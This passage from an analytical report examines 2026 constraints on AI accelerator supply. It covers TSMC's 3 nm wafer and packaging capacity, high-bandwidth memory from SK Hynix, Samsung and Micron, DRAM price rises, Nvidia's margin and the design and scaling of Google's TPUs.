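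A B200 has two dies of about this size, so one wafer holds enough for at most 31 B200s, and defects reduce that number. If flaws fell at random at a rate of 0.1 per square centimetre (an assumption for illustration), only 44% of the dies on a wafer, or about 28, would be flawless. Designers include spare circuits so that many of the flawed dies can still be used. The H100's die has 144 blocks of arithmetic units, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 switched on.

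A lithography machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 mm²) at once, so no die can be much larger than the H100's. Packaging gets around this limit by joining several dies. TSMC said in October that it was mass-producing packages with five times the maximum exposure area and developing versions with nine and 14 times.

The bases for these packages also have to be cut from round wafers. The formula is too crude for such large pieces (it gives about six for the fivefold base), so the table below counts how many square bases fit in straight rows and columns.

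| Piece | Area | Pieces per 300 mm wafer | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die the size of the H100's | 814 mm² | 63 | 73% |
| Base of 5 exposures | 4,290 mm² | 12 | 73% |
| Base of 9 exposures | 7,722 mm² | 5 | 55% |
| Base of 14 exposures | 12,012 mm² | 2 | 34% |

Fewer large packages fit on a wafer, but each carries more processors, so computing power per wafer does not fall in proportion. For packages the size of five exposures, the share of the wafer lost at the edge is no greater than for single dies. At 14 exposures, two-thirds of the wafer is wasted, and a packaging wafer carries less than half as much silicon as at five. A faulty joint also costs more in a larger package.

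Square panels waste less area than round wafers. A panel as wide as the wafer would hold 16 of the smallest base, nine of the middle one and four of the largest, compared with 12, five and two on the wafer. TSMC is building a pilot line for a panel process called CoPoS. In July 2026 Wei said the process needed about another year to mature.

### From a packaging shortage to a wafer shortage

Packaging was the tighter limit on supply in 2023 and 2024. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet about 80% of its customers' demand for CoWoS packaging and expected the shortage to end in about a year and a half. Processor wafers were easier to get, partly because accelerators then used TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, while Apple had moved its newest phone chips to 3 nm.

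TSMC then expanded packaging much faster than wafer production. Focus Taiwan's report on the company's April 2026 technology symposium puts annual growth from 2022 to 2027 at more than 80% for CoWoS capacity and about 25% for 3 nm. Compounded over five years, those rates give increases of about 19-fold and threefold. The 25% figure probably covers 3 nm and 5 nm together, because 3 nm production had barely begun in 2022. An analyst on TSMC's July call also read it that way.

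By October 2025 both were very tight, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3, were also moving to 3 nm, which phone chips also used. In January, in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the bottleneck was TSMC's wafer supply, not electricity. Cloud companies had told him they had planned their power five or six years earlier.

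The evidence for the rest of 2026 is less clear. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed Intel's rival packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which implies that some customers had wafers they could not get packaged. When an analyst on the call asked whether demand at 3 nm and below was more than 30–50% above supply, Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big.

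Wafer supply probably still limited production more than packaging did in 2026, because packaging has substitutes. TSMC sends some packaging work to specialist companies, which are expanding, as Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. A writer on SemiWiki thinks TSMC has no competition among contract foundries for 3 nm wafers. The writer is an enthusiast, but customers' behaviour supports this judgement.

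### Factories ordered now open in 2028

On the October 2026 call, TSMC confirmed capital spending of $60–64 billion for the year, up from the $52–56 billion it had planned at the start of the year. Between 70% and 80% goes to advanced processes and 10–20% to packaging, testing, masks and other items. Wei blamed part of the July increase on higher tool prices, so not all of the extra spending adds capacity.

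TSMC has nearly 25 factories under construction by the count in 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度*. The transcript in 华尔街见闻 has nearly 20, which fits the breakdown Wei gave of 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. They include four for 3 nm:

| 3 nm factory | Volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory announced in October 2026 | first half of 2028 |
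| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, so the new 3 nm factories are a change of policy. But they come late for the present shortage. TSMC (2026) told investors in April that a factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A factory approved in December 2025, before a year of sharply rising GPU rents, would open between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028 and reach full output between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030.

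TSMC can speed up existing projects, but not by much. It first planned to start production at its second Arizona factory in 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date to the second half of 2027 after American customers urged it to hurry, Focus Taiwan reported, and in October it settled on the third quarter. Even with the building's shell already finished, TSMC gained no more than about a year. Wei said in January that the company's $52–56 billion spending plan for 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027.

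In the meantime, TSMC is increasing output from its existing factories. It is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, shifting work between processes and closing two old plants to free up space for more advanced production. Its new 2 nm lines are also filling up, and it expects their annual capacity to more than double in 2027.

Wafer prices do little to ration supply. Wei said in July that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase, and TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". If GPU rents double, the main effect on TSMC is therefore that customers forecast higher demand, and TSMC has to decide whether to believe them.

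### Who gets the capacity

TSMC plans capacity with its customers two to three years ahead and does not publish how much each receives. Supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) say that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, and that Annapurna, Amazon's chip subsidiary, has recently obtained more 3 nm capacity.

The few available estimates of each company's share of CoWoS capacity are old. A Morgan Stanley forecast from mid-2025 gave Nvidia about 60% of CoWoS wafers in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%, with only a few per cent each for Amazon and MediaTek. Broadcom's share is mostly for Google's TPUs and has probably turned out higher than forecast, given how fast TPU shipments grew in 2026. MediaTek, best known for phone processors, also works on a version of the TPU. Apple hardly appears in such forecasts because phone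 chips do not need CoWoS, so it competes with Nvidia for wafers but not for packaging.

There is no comparable breakdown for 3 nm or 2 nm wafers. TSMC's accounts for 2024 list two unnamed customers with 22% and 12% of total revenue, and analysts take these to be Apple and Nvidia. Revenue has since shifted towards AI. High-performance computing, a category that covers accelerators, other server processors and network chips, brought in about $18.5 billion (55% of TSMC's revenue) in the last quarter of 2025 and $31.8 billion (68%) in the third quarter of 2026. Smartphone revenue fell from roughly $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion over the same period, partly for seasonal reasons, so high-performance computing accounted for all of the growth.

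A shortage forces TSMC to choose how to divide its capacity among customers, and planning years ahead favours a customer of Nvidia's size over a start-up with uncertain sales. Wei said in April, "We do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers," and he may well be sincere. TSMC must also divide capacity between types of chip, because agents need more ordinary processors as well as accelerators, and both use the same advanced wafers. Wei said TSMC works with customers to balance the two. HBM makers also need some 3 nm capacity for the dies at the bottom of their memory stacks.

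TSMC checks whether its customers' combined orders reflect real demand. Wei told analysts in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that all the truths put together were not the truth. Several designers may be counting on the same data-centre contract, for example, and all of them order as if they will win it. TSMC therefore talks directly to the cloud companies. By October it was also sending its own teams to check construction and power at American data centres, since chips left in a warehouse this year are likely to lead to cancelled orders next year.

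### Does TSMC build too little?

Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that the shortage stems from a lack of investment in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and that TSMC has been a "de facto brake" on AI. TSMC's spending did fall, from an average of $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 to about $30 billion in each of 2023 and 2024. More wafer factories would not have helped at the time, because packaging was limiting production, but additional factories started in 2023 would have been opening around 2026, when wafers ran short.

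The decision looked more sensible then than it does now. TSMC's revenue fell by about 9% in 2023 because of weak demand for phones and computers, and AI processors for servers made up only about 6% of the total. In January 2026 Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and said careless spending would be "a big disaster".

A fall in sales would hurt TSMC's margin much more if it followed two more years of heavy investment. In the third quarter of 2026 TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion and a gross margin of 66.4%, so production cost about $15.7 billion. If 60% of this cost is fixed, which is plausible for an industry whose main expense is equipment, a 30% fall in sales at unchanged prices would cut the margin to about 58%, still above TSMC's long-term floor of 56%. But if TSMC had first invested for two more years at the 2026 rate, a total of $124 billion, and the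 new capacity brought in no revenue, writing off that investment over five years would add $6.2 billion to quarterly costs and cut the margin to about 39%. This estimate is somewhat too low because older equipment would drop out of the accounts in the meantime, but prices would probably fall too, which would reduce the margin.

TSMC would stay profitable even then, so "disaster" is too strong for a slump of this size. The division of revenue helps explain its caution. Making AI accelerators for nearly all the world's designers brought TSMC roughly $22 billion in 2025, a percentage of its revenue in the high teens. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from AI computing hardware in nine months of that year. TSMC would have to pay for any idle factories itself, whereas most of the profit lost by building too few would have gone to its customers.

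A dominant supplier also loses little business by leaving orders unfilled for a while, as long as customers have no alternative. TSMC's customers may be gaining some. Several have begun talks with Intel and Samsung, and Elon Musk's Terafab project aims to build its own factories. Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others.

Its capital spending has doubled since 2024, but so has its revenue. Capital spending was 33% of revenue in 2024, 34% in 2025 and, on TSMC's own forecasts, about 35% in 2026, so TSMC is growing fast without taking much more risk relative to its size. Wendell Huang, its finance chief, said in April that he expected revenue to keep growing faster than investment. With hindsight, Thompson's criticism is fair for 2023 and 2024. It is still partly fair in 2026, because TSMC sees a very big gap and good demand until 2029 or 2030, yet invests about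 the same share of its revenue as before. Analysts expect it to spend more in 2027, with an average forecast of $75 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

### A margin of 66%

TSMC (2025) reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025. A year later the margin was seven points higher, and TSMC now brings in $2.98 of revenue for each dollar of production cost, up from $2.47. Nvidia brings in $3.97. TSMC's margin had fallen slightly from 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2 nm chips, which are less profitable at first.

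Full factories explain much of the rise, since they spread fixed costs over more wafers. An analyst at Arete estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% for a second year running. Huang replied that higher prices had only covered inflation in tools, materials and labour. Both can be true, because the average also rises when customers switch to newer, more expensive processes. TSMC could clearly charge more, and it may be moving towards doing so. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources heard the company assert its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

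### Dependence on ASML and Taiwan

ASML is the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, and Samsung, Intel and the memory makers buy them too. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October it acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, but said it had ordered well in advance. ASML announced in July that it would expand its capacity for 2028, so TSMC could face a further wait for any machines beyond those it has already secured before new factories can produce chips.

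TSMC plans to adopt ASML's newest machine, the high-NA model, in 2030, later than some competitors. The machine prints finer patterns but costs much more. It exposes only half the usual area, about 429 mm², so a die the size of the H100's would need two exposures joined without error. The delay is therefore less of a handicap for large accelerators than it might seem.

The location of the factories is a greater risk. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and a blockade could stop production without damaging the factories. Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported liquefied natural gas. In April 2026, during a crisis in the Middle East, TSMC told investors that it expected no disruption in the near term and that the government had secured enough gas "through at least May", about six weeks away. Wei had said in January that he worried about electricity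 in Taiwan before he worried about power for data centres.

TSMC's expansion in Arizona is slowly reducing this dependence. In July the company raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, and Wei says the quality of production is almost equal to Taiwan's. Once the whole site is finished, it should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, but the company has given no date. TSMC always starts its newest process in Taiwan, close to its research teams. Packaging in Arizona is further behind than wafer production. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant there. Until that plant opens, many processors made in the United States will have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging.

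TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years. At the revenue it forecasts for the last quarter of 2026, that would be $6 billion to $9 billion a year, a modest cost for some protection against losing production in Taiwan. The protection is limited, because by Wei's figures for building and starting up a factory, replacing the island's output would take three to five years, even if ASML could supply the machines.

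## High-bandwidth memory: three suppliers for every accelerator

A processor from TSMC needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to work as an accelerator. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the HBM used outside China. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers, and the same three companies make most of the world's DRAM. Every kind of DRAM was in short supply in 2026.

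### How memory limits the number of users

The limit of 238 tokens a second for a small model on an H100 follows from a general rule:

tokens per second for one request ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Take a model with 40 billion weights of one byte each, running on an H200 (141 gigabytes of memory, 4.8 terabytes a second). Reading 40 gigabytes for every token allows at most 120 tokens a second. Batching lets many requests share that reading, but each request also has data of its own. The model keeps a record of the text so far, the KV cache, and rereads it for every new token. With N requests at once, the limit on total output becomes:

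total tokens per second ≤ N × bandwidth ÷ (weights + N × cache)

If each cache takes up one gigabyte, the H200 can produce:

| Requests at once | Gigabytes read per step | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 117 | 117 |
| 10 | 50 | 960 | 96 |
| 100 | 140 | 3,429 | 34 |

At 100 requests the memory is full, although the chip is using only about a seventh of its peak arithmetic speed. An H100, which has the same arithmetic speed but 80 gigabytes of slower memory, has room for 40 requests and produces at most 1,675 tokens a second. Better memory alone therefore doubles the output. Agents make the memory shortage worse because their long tasks build up large caches.

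### From wafer to stack

HBM starts as DRAM on an ordinary silicon wafer. The maker etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafer down from about three-quarters of a millimetre to a few hundredths, which exposes the ends of the vias. It then tests the dies and cuts them apart. Machines stack eight or 12 good dies on a base die, which handles traffic with the processor, and bond the layers together. The maker tests the finished stack before shipping it.

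One bad layer can ruin a stack, so taller stacks are more likely to fail. If each layer has a 98% chance of being sound and well bonded (an illustrative figure), 85% of eight-layer stacks would work (0.98⁸), compared with 78% of 12-layer stacks and 72% of 16-layer stacks. Spare connections save some stacks that would otherwise fail.

These losses are one reason HBM uses so much silicon. The vias and the wide connection to the processor also take up space that could hold memory cells. Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, said HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio is rising with each generation (cited in S&P Global, 2026).

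### Samsung catches up with HBM4

HBM4, the memory in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, doubles the number of data lines per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. Samsung's version runs each line at 11.7 gigabits a second, compared with a maximum of 9.6 for the previous generation, HBM3E (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Together, these changes raise the bandwidth of each stack from 1.2 to 3.0 terabytes a second.

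Samsung had lagged badly in HBM3E. For HBM4 it took the risk of using its newest DRAM process, while its competitors began with the process they had used for HBM3E. Samsung also made the base die in its own 4 nm foundry. It started commercial shipments to its largest customer in February 2026, and Micron began shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin in March.

SK Hynix, the long-standing leader, was late with HBM4. The research firm TrendForce said in June that signal-timing problems had delayed customer qualification and pushed volume production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*). SK Hynix now says that its HBM4 yields are above plan and that it will ship more HBM4 than HBM3E in the fourth quarter.

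The research firm Counterpoint put SK Hynix at 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 64% a year earlier, with Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. The only third-quarter figures are estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, based on regional export statistics, of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. That would put Samsung ahead for the first time in this boom.

The reversal probably comes from a difference between Bernstein's and Counterpoint's methods. Bernstein's growth rates, 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix, imply that the two were almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint put SK Hynix's share at about one and a half times Samsung's. Applying the same growth rates to Counterpoint's shares, with Micron's revenue unchanged, gives SK Hynix about 47% and Samsung 37%. That agrees with Samsung's statement that its HBM share had caught up with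 its share of all DRAM, about 38%. Counterpoint does expect Samsung to lead in 2027, and UBS forecasts that Samsung will supply 41% of bits and SK Hynix 39%.

### Output sold years ahead

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of HBM revenue, April–June 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| Share of all DRAM revenue, July–September 2026 | 28.7% | 37.8% | 20.6% |
| Operating margin, latest quarter | 80% | 72% (chip division) | 81% |
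| Output committed in advance | over half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | all HBM for 2027 | over 75% of 2027 output |

SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won between July and September, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. It keeps a larger share of its revenue as profit than Nvidia does.

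SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" until 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice the HBM it could supply, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. "Sold out" includes orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts with 14 large customers cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. These contracts usually run for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range.

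Samsung has signed long-term contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It aims to place 60–70% of its 2030 capacity under such contracts, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Micron's contracts are the most binding. On its September earnings call, managers described 26 agreements, some lasting until 2031, that oblige customers to pay whether or not they take the memory. The outstanding orders total about $150 billion, and customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

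Deposits make these orders more credible than forecasts, but the "twice the supply" figure should be treated with the same suspicion as the overlapping forecasts that customers give TSMC. The memory makers are also negotiating five-year deals, and they benefit if buyers expect a long shortage.

New plants will do little to ease the shortage before 2028. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant in Cheongju to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and its first plant at Yongin starts up in 2027. Micron said in December 2025 that its first new plant in Idaho would produce wafers from mid-2027. Samsung's next large line at Pyeongtaek, P5, is due in 2028.

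Samsung plans to spend 76.8 trillion won on its chip business in 2026, and Micron about $25 billion in the six months to early March 2027, with most of the increase going into buildings. SK Hynix is more cautious than its sales talk implies. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company will put up the shells of new plants early but open the clean rooms in phases and install equipment only as demand requires. It has good reason to be cautious, since all three companies made heavy losses in the last DRAM slump, in 2023.

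### Competition from phones and servers

Counterpoint put DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $200 billion, nearly five times the level of a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Shipments in bits grew by only about 4%. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte. HBM revenue almost doubled over the year, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary server and PC memory rose sixfold.

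This has made HBM less lucrative than ordinary memory. Korean newspapers reported in November 2025 that Nvidia would pay SK Hynix about $560 for a 12-layer HBM4 stack, 50% more than for HBM3E. A stack holds 36 gigabytes, so that is about $15.60 per gigabyte. This was well above the price of ordinary memory at the time, but by the third quarter of 2026 the average price of all DRAM was roughly the same. Because a wafer of HBM yields less than a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, the ordinary wafer brought in about three times as much revenue, with far less work in stacking and testing.

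TrendForce found that SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM while its HBM4 was delayed. All three HBM suppliers have since agreed prices for most or all of their 2027 output. Micron described the price increase as sharp, and both Micron and SK Hynix expect it to narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM. Accelerator designers now have to outbid the makers of servers, laptops and phones for the same memory production capacity.

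AI causes the shortage of ordinary memory in two ways. First, HBM takes up wafers that could otherwise be used for ordinary DRAM. Bernstein's estimates imply HBM revenue of about $20 billion in the third quarter, a tenth of the DRAM total. At similar prices per gigabyte, HBM also makes up about a tenth of the bits, but because it needs three times the area per bit, it uses roughly a quarter of the wafers. Second, AI agents need CPUs, which use ordinary DRAM. Counterpoint estimates that AI data centres have gone from four GPUs per CPU to two. SK Hynix's shipments of its main type of server memory rose by more than 40% in one quarter.

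Buyers of consumer devices have the least power in the competition for memory. SK Hynix expects shipments of PCs and phones to fall because memory is expensive and scarce. Micron earned an 88% margin on consumer memory, and its client business was its only unit to ship less than in the previous quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*). Samsung both makes memory and uses it in its own devices. Its chips earned 99% of its operating profit in the third quarter, while its phones and appliances lost money (정, 2026, *'반도체의 힘' 삼성전자, 영업익 99% 책임*).

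The shortage has also spread to flash storage. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, found that flash revenue rose by around 400% in a year while the number of bits sold rose by 14%, so the average price per bit more than quadrupled.

DRAM prices are still rising, but more slowly. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose nearly 30% in each of the second and third quarters. TrendForce forecasts that contract prices will rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% with HBM included, as 박 (2026) reports in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가*. Price caps in long-term contracts now cover about half of all purchases, and makers of PCs and phones can hardly pay more.

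### Does memory explain Nvidia's falling margin?

Nvidia forecasts that its gross margin will fall from 74.8% to about 71.5%, equivalent to about $4.3 billion in extra costs in the quarter to January 2027. Nvidia does not publish what it pays for memory, but we can estimate it roughly.

At the reported prices, eight HBM4 stacks cost about $4,500 per GPU, some $1,500 more than eight HBM3E stacks. Ordinary memory adds more to the cost. Counterpoint estimates that each central processor in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of it, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation. There are two GPUs for each of these processors, so the increase is about 500 gigabytes per GPU, which would cost $7,600 at the third quarter's average price, or $3,800 if Nvidia pays half. Together with the extra HBM cost, this would add $4.3 billion to Nvidia's costs at about 470,000 Rubin GPUs if it pays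 the average price for ordinary memory, or 810,000 if it pays half. Those are plausible GPU volumes for one quarter. The effect on the margin would be smaller if Nvidia charges enough extra for Rubin.

Memory is therefore expensive enough to explain the fall, but the cost of launching a new generation of chips could explain it too. When Nvidia introduced Blackwell, its margin dropped by about three points, excluding a charge for chips it could not sell to China, and was back at 75% by the quarter to July 2026. This time Nvidia forecasts a recovery to only 72–73% for the whole of the following fiscal year. Launch costs should have faded by then, but the higher HBM prices for 2027 will have just taken effect, so memory is a better explanation for the weak recovery than for the initial drop.

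### Is memory the tightest limit?

Designers are accepting less memory in their accelerators, which is the best evidence that memory limits the supply of accelerators. According to press reports, Nvidia has lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4 and will replace some 12-layer stacks with eight-layer ones. SK Hynix confirmed that unnamed customers were choosing stacks with fewer layers, and said they wanted to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory.

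At the 98% yield per layer assumed above, 12,000 dies make about 785 working 12-layer stacks or 1,276 eight-layer stacks, 63% more. But each eight-layer stack holds a third less memory, so each accelerator can serve fewer users unless denser dies make up the difference. SK Hynix expects its next version, HBM4E, to recover much of the lost capacity. For example, if its dies held 32 gigabits instead of 24, an eight-layer stack would hold 32 gigabytes, close to the 36 in current 12-layer stacks.

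There is similar evidence that 3 nm wafers and packaging limit production, since TSMC admits to shortages of both. SK Hynix also moved HBM capacity to ordinary DRAM in mid-2026, which suggests that some available stacks had no processor waiting for them, although SK Hynix's stacks had not yet passed qualification.

HBM supply can also respond to price. About three-quarters of DRAM wafers still go into other products, and a maker with enough stacking equipment can convert some of those lines to HBM long before a new factory opens. HBM is probably the tightest limit on how much memory each accelerator has, and the fastest-rising part of its cost. But TSMC's 3 nm wafers look at least as restrictive for the number of accelerators made in 2027, because Nvidia can pay to divert DRAM from phones but cannot buy 3 nm capacity that does not exist.

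## Google's TPU: the custom accelerator that reached scale

Google is the only company besides Nvidia whose chips make up more than a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Its tensor processing unit (TPU) needs the same TSMC wafers and high-bandwidth memory as an Nvidia GPU. For most of the TPU's history, Google built it only for its own data centres, but in 2026 it began selling TPUs to other companies to use in their own.

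### From one inference chip to four systems in a year

Google began work on the TPU in 2013 and had the first chip in service by 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), by Norman Jouppi and colleagues, describes the chip and explains that Google wanted it because speech recognition would double the computing power its data centres needed if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

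The first TPU could only run finished models. It had a grid of 256 by 256 arithmetic cells, each of which did one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second:

65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations per second

Jouppi and colleagues found that the first TPU ran Google's own inference programs 15 to 30 times as fast as the server processor and Nvidia GPU of the time. They were measuring their employer's chip, and the GPU had no special support for the 8-bit numbers that the TPU used. They reported that the chip's main weakness was its ordinary memory, which delivered only 34 gigabytes a second, so four of the six test programs spent most of their time waiting for data. Google switched to high-bandwidth memory in the second generation, which could also train models.

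| TPU | Year | Use | Most chips in one pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 2015 | inference | no pods |
| v2 | 2017 | both | 256 |
| v3 | 2018 | both | 1,024 |
| v4 | 2021 | both | 4,096 |
| v5p | 2023 | both | 8,960 |
| Trillium (sixth generation) | 2024 | both | 256 |
| Ironwood (seventh) | 2025 | both | 9,216 |
| 8t (eighth) | 2026 | mainly training | 9,600 |

A pod is a group of TPUs joined by Google's fast chip-to-chip links. In April 2026, Vahdat announced separate chips for training (8t) and inference (8i) in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. A chip designed for both jobs always has parts that one job hardly uses.

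Two more systems followed in November. The 8tx is for confidential inference, for example by governments and regulated companies. The 8i Max has twice the arithmetic speed, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth of the 8i. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* explains that the 8i Max puts two chips in one package, so the gain comes from fitting twice as much silicon in a rack.

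According to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing performance of an Ironwood pod, with only 4% more chips. Part of that gain may come from lower numerical precision, since the eighth generation adds support for a 4-bit format, as heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* notes. If Google compared the new chip's 4-bit speed with the old one's 8-bit speed, the gain per chip at equal precision would be closer to 40%, because 4-bit arithmetic runs about twice as fast as 8-bit. In mid-November Google Cloud still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon", so Ironwood was the newest TPU on general release.

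### The systolic array, step by step

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of small cells that each hold one weight. Numbers move from cell to cell on each clock cycle.

Take four weights in a two-by-two grid, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The chip has to multiply two inputs, (5, 6) and (7, 8), by this matrix. At every step each cell does the same thing:

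1. It multiplies the number arriving from the left by its own weight.
2. It adds the sum arriving from the cell above.
3. It passes the input number to the right and the new sum down.

The first number of each input enters the top row. The second enters the bottom row one step later, as the sum from the top row arrives.

| Step | Top left (1) | Top right (2) | Bottom left (3) | Bottom right (4) |
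|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×1 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 7×1 = 7 | 5×2 = 10 | 5 + 6×3 = **23** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 7×2 = 14 | 7 + 8×3 = **31** | 10 + 6×4 = **34** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 14 + 8×4 = **46** |

The results leave at the bottom: (23, 34) for the first input and (31, 46) for the second. The grid has done eight multiplications after reading eight numbers, four weights and four inputs. A processor that fetched both factors for each multiplication would have read 16. The saving grows with the size of the grid. In a grid 256 cells wide, each read of an input number supplies 256 multiplications, and no partial sum goes back to memory while it moves through the grid.

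The cells in the example were idle half the time, because the grid has to fill and drain. For a grid n cells wide and B inputs, the busy share is:

B ÷ (B + 2n − 2)

With 256 cells a side, that gives 33% for 256 inputs and 95% for 10,000. Real chips lose less, since they can start on the next batch while the last one drains. The loss from small matrices is harder to avoid, as a 100-by-100 matrix fills only 15% of a 256-by-256 grid. Nvidia's GPUs have many small matrix units, which handle awkward shapes better but need more data traffic to keep them busy. The TPU therefore works best on the large, regular multiplications that dominate big language models.

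### How TPUs form a pod

Each chip in an Ironwood pod has direct links to six neighbours, as in a three-dimensional lattice. Links also join the opposite faces of the lattice, so no chip sits at an edge. The pod is made up of 144 blocks of 64 chips. Links within a block are fixed, but those between blocks run through optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre to another. Google can turn the mirrors to leave out a block with a broken chip, or to divide the pod into "slices" that it rents to different customers.

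Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins far fewer chips, but any of its 72 GPUs can reach any other through a single layer of switches. In a TPU lattice of 16 by 24 by 24 chips, a message may have to cross up to 32 links (8 + 12 + 12). This distance matters little in much of training, where chips mostly pass results around a ring of neighbours, but more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on distant chips.

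The eighth generation doubles the speed of the links to 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) a second per chip, according to heise. A GPU of Nvidia's Rubin generation reaches 3.6 terabytes a second. Google's advantage is in the number of chips it can connect. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, described a further network, Virgo, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). It can connect a million accelerators across several data-centre sites, equal to about 104 TPU 8t pods.

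### What Broadcom, MediaTek and TSMC contribute

Google decides how a TPU's arithmetic units, memory and links should work, writes the compiler and builds the optical switches. Broadcom turns the design into a physical layout, adds the circuits that send data off the chip at high speed, and orders the manufacturing. TSMC makes the dies and packages them with the memory. Google pays Broadcom for the finished chips, so TPU revenue appears in Broadcom's accounts. The price covers TSMC's bill and Broadcom's profit.

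In April 2026 Google and Broadcom extended their arrangement. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes Broadcom's securities filing, which describes a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. A second agreement covers networking and other components for Google's AI racks up to 2031. The agreements protect Broadcom against Google taking the work in-house and give Google a claim on scarce parts.

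The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that Google had chosen MediaTek to help with an upcoming TPU, partly because MediaTek charged less per chip than Broadcom and had a close relationship with TSMC. A second partner gives Google more bargaining power over the design fee, but it doesn't add production capacity, because MediaTek's version needs the same factories.

### The largest owner of AI computing power

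TPUs made Google the largest owner of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google held about a quarter of the world total, and TPUs made up roughly three-quarters of its holdings. Without them, Google would have had a little over a million H100-equivalents, or about 6% of the world total.

TPU capacity has grown quickly since. Broadcom's shipments in the second and third quarters of 2026 added three-quarters as much capacity as all TPUs up to the end of 2025.

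Google still can't meet all the demand for its cloud services. Pichai told investors in April that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand, and in July that the company remained "supply constrained". Google also still buys Nvidia's GPUs, because many of its cloud customers want them.

### From renting to selling

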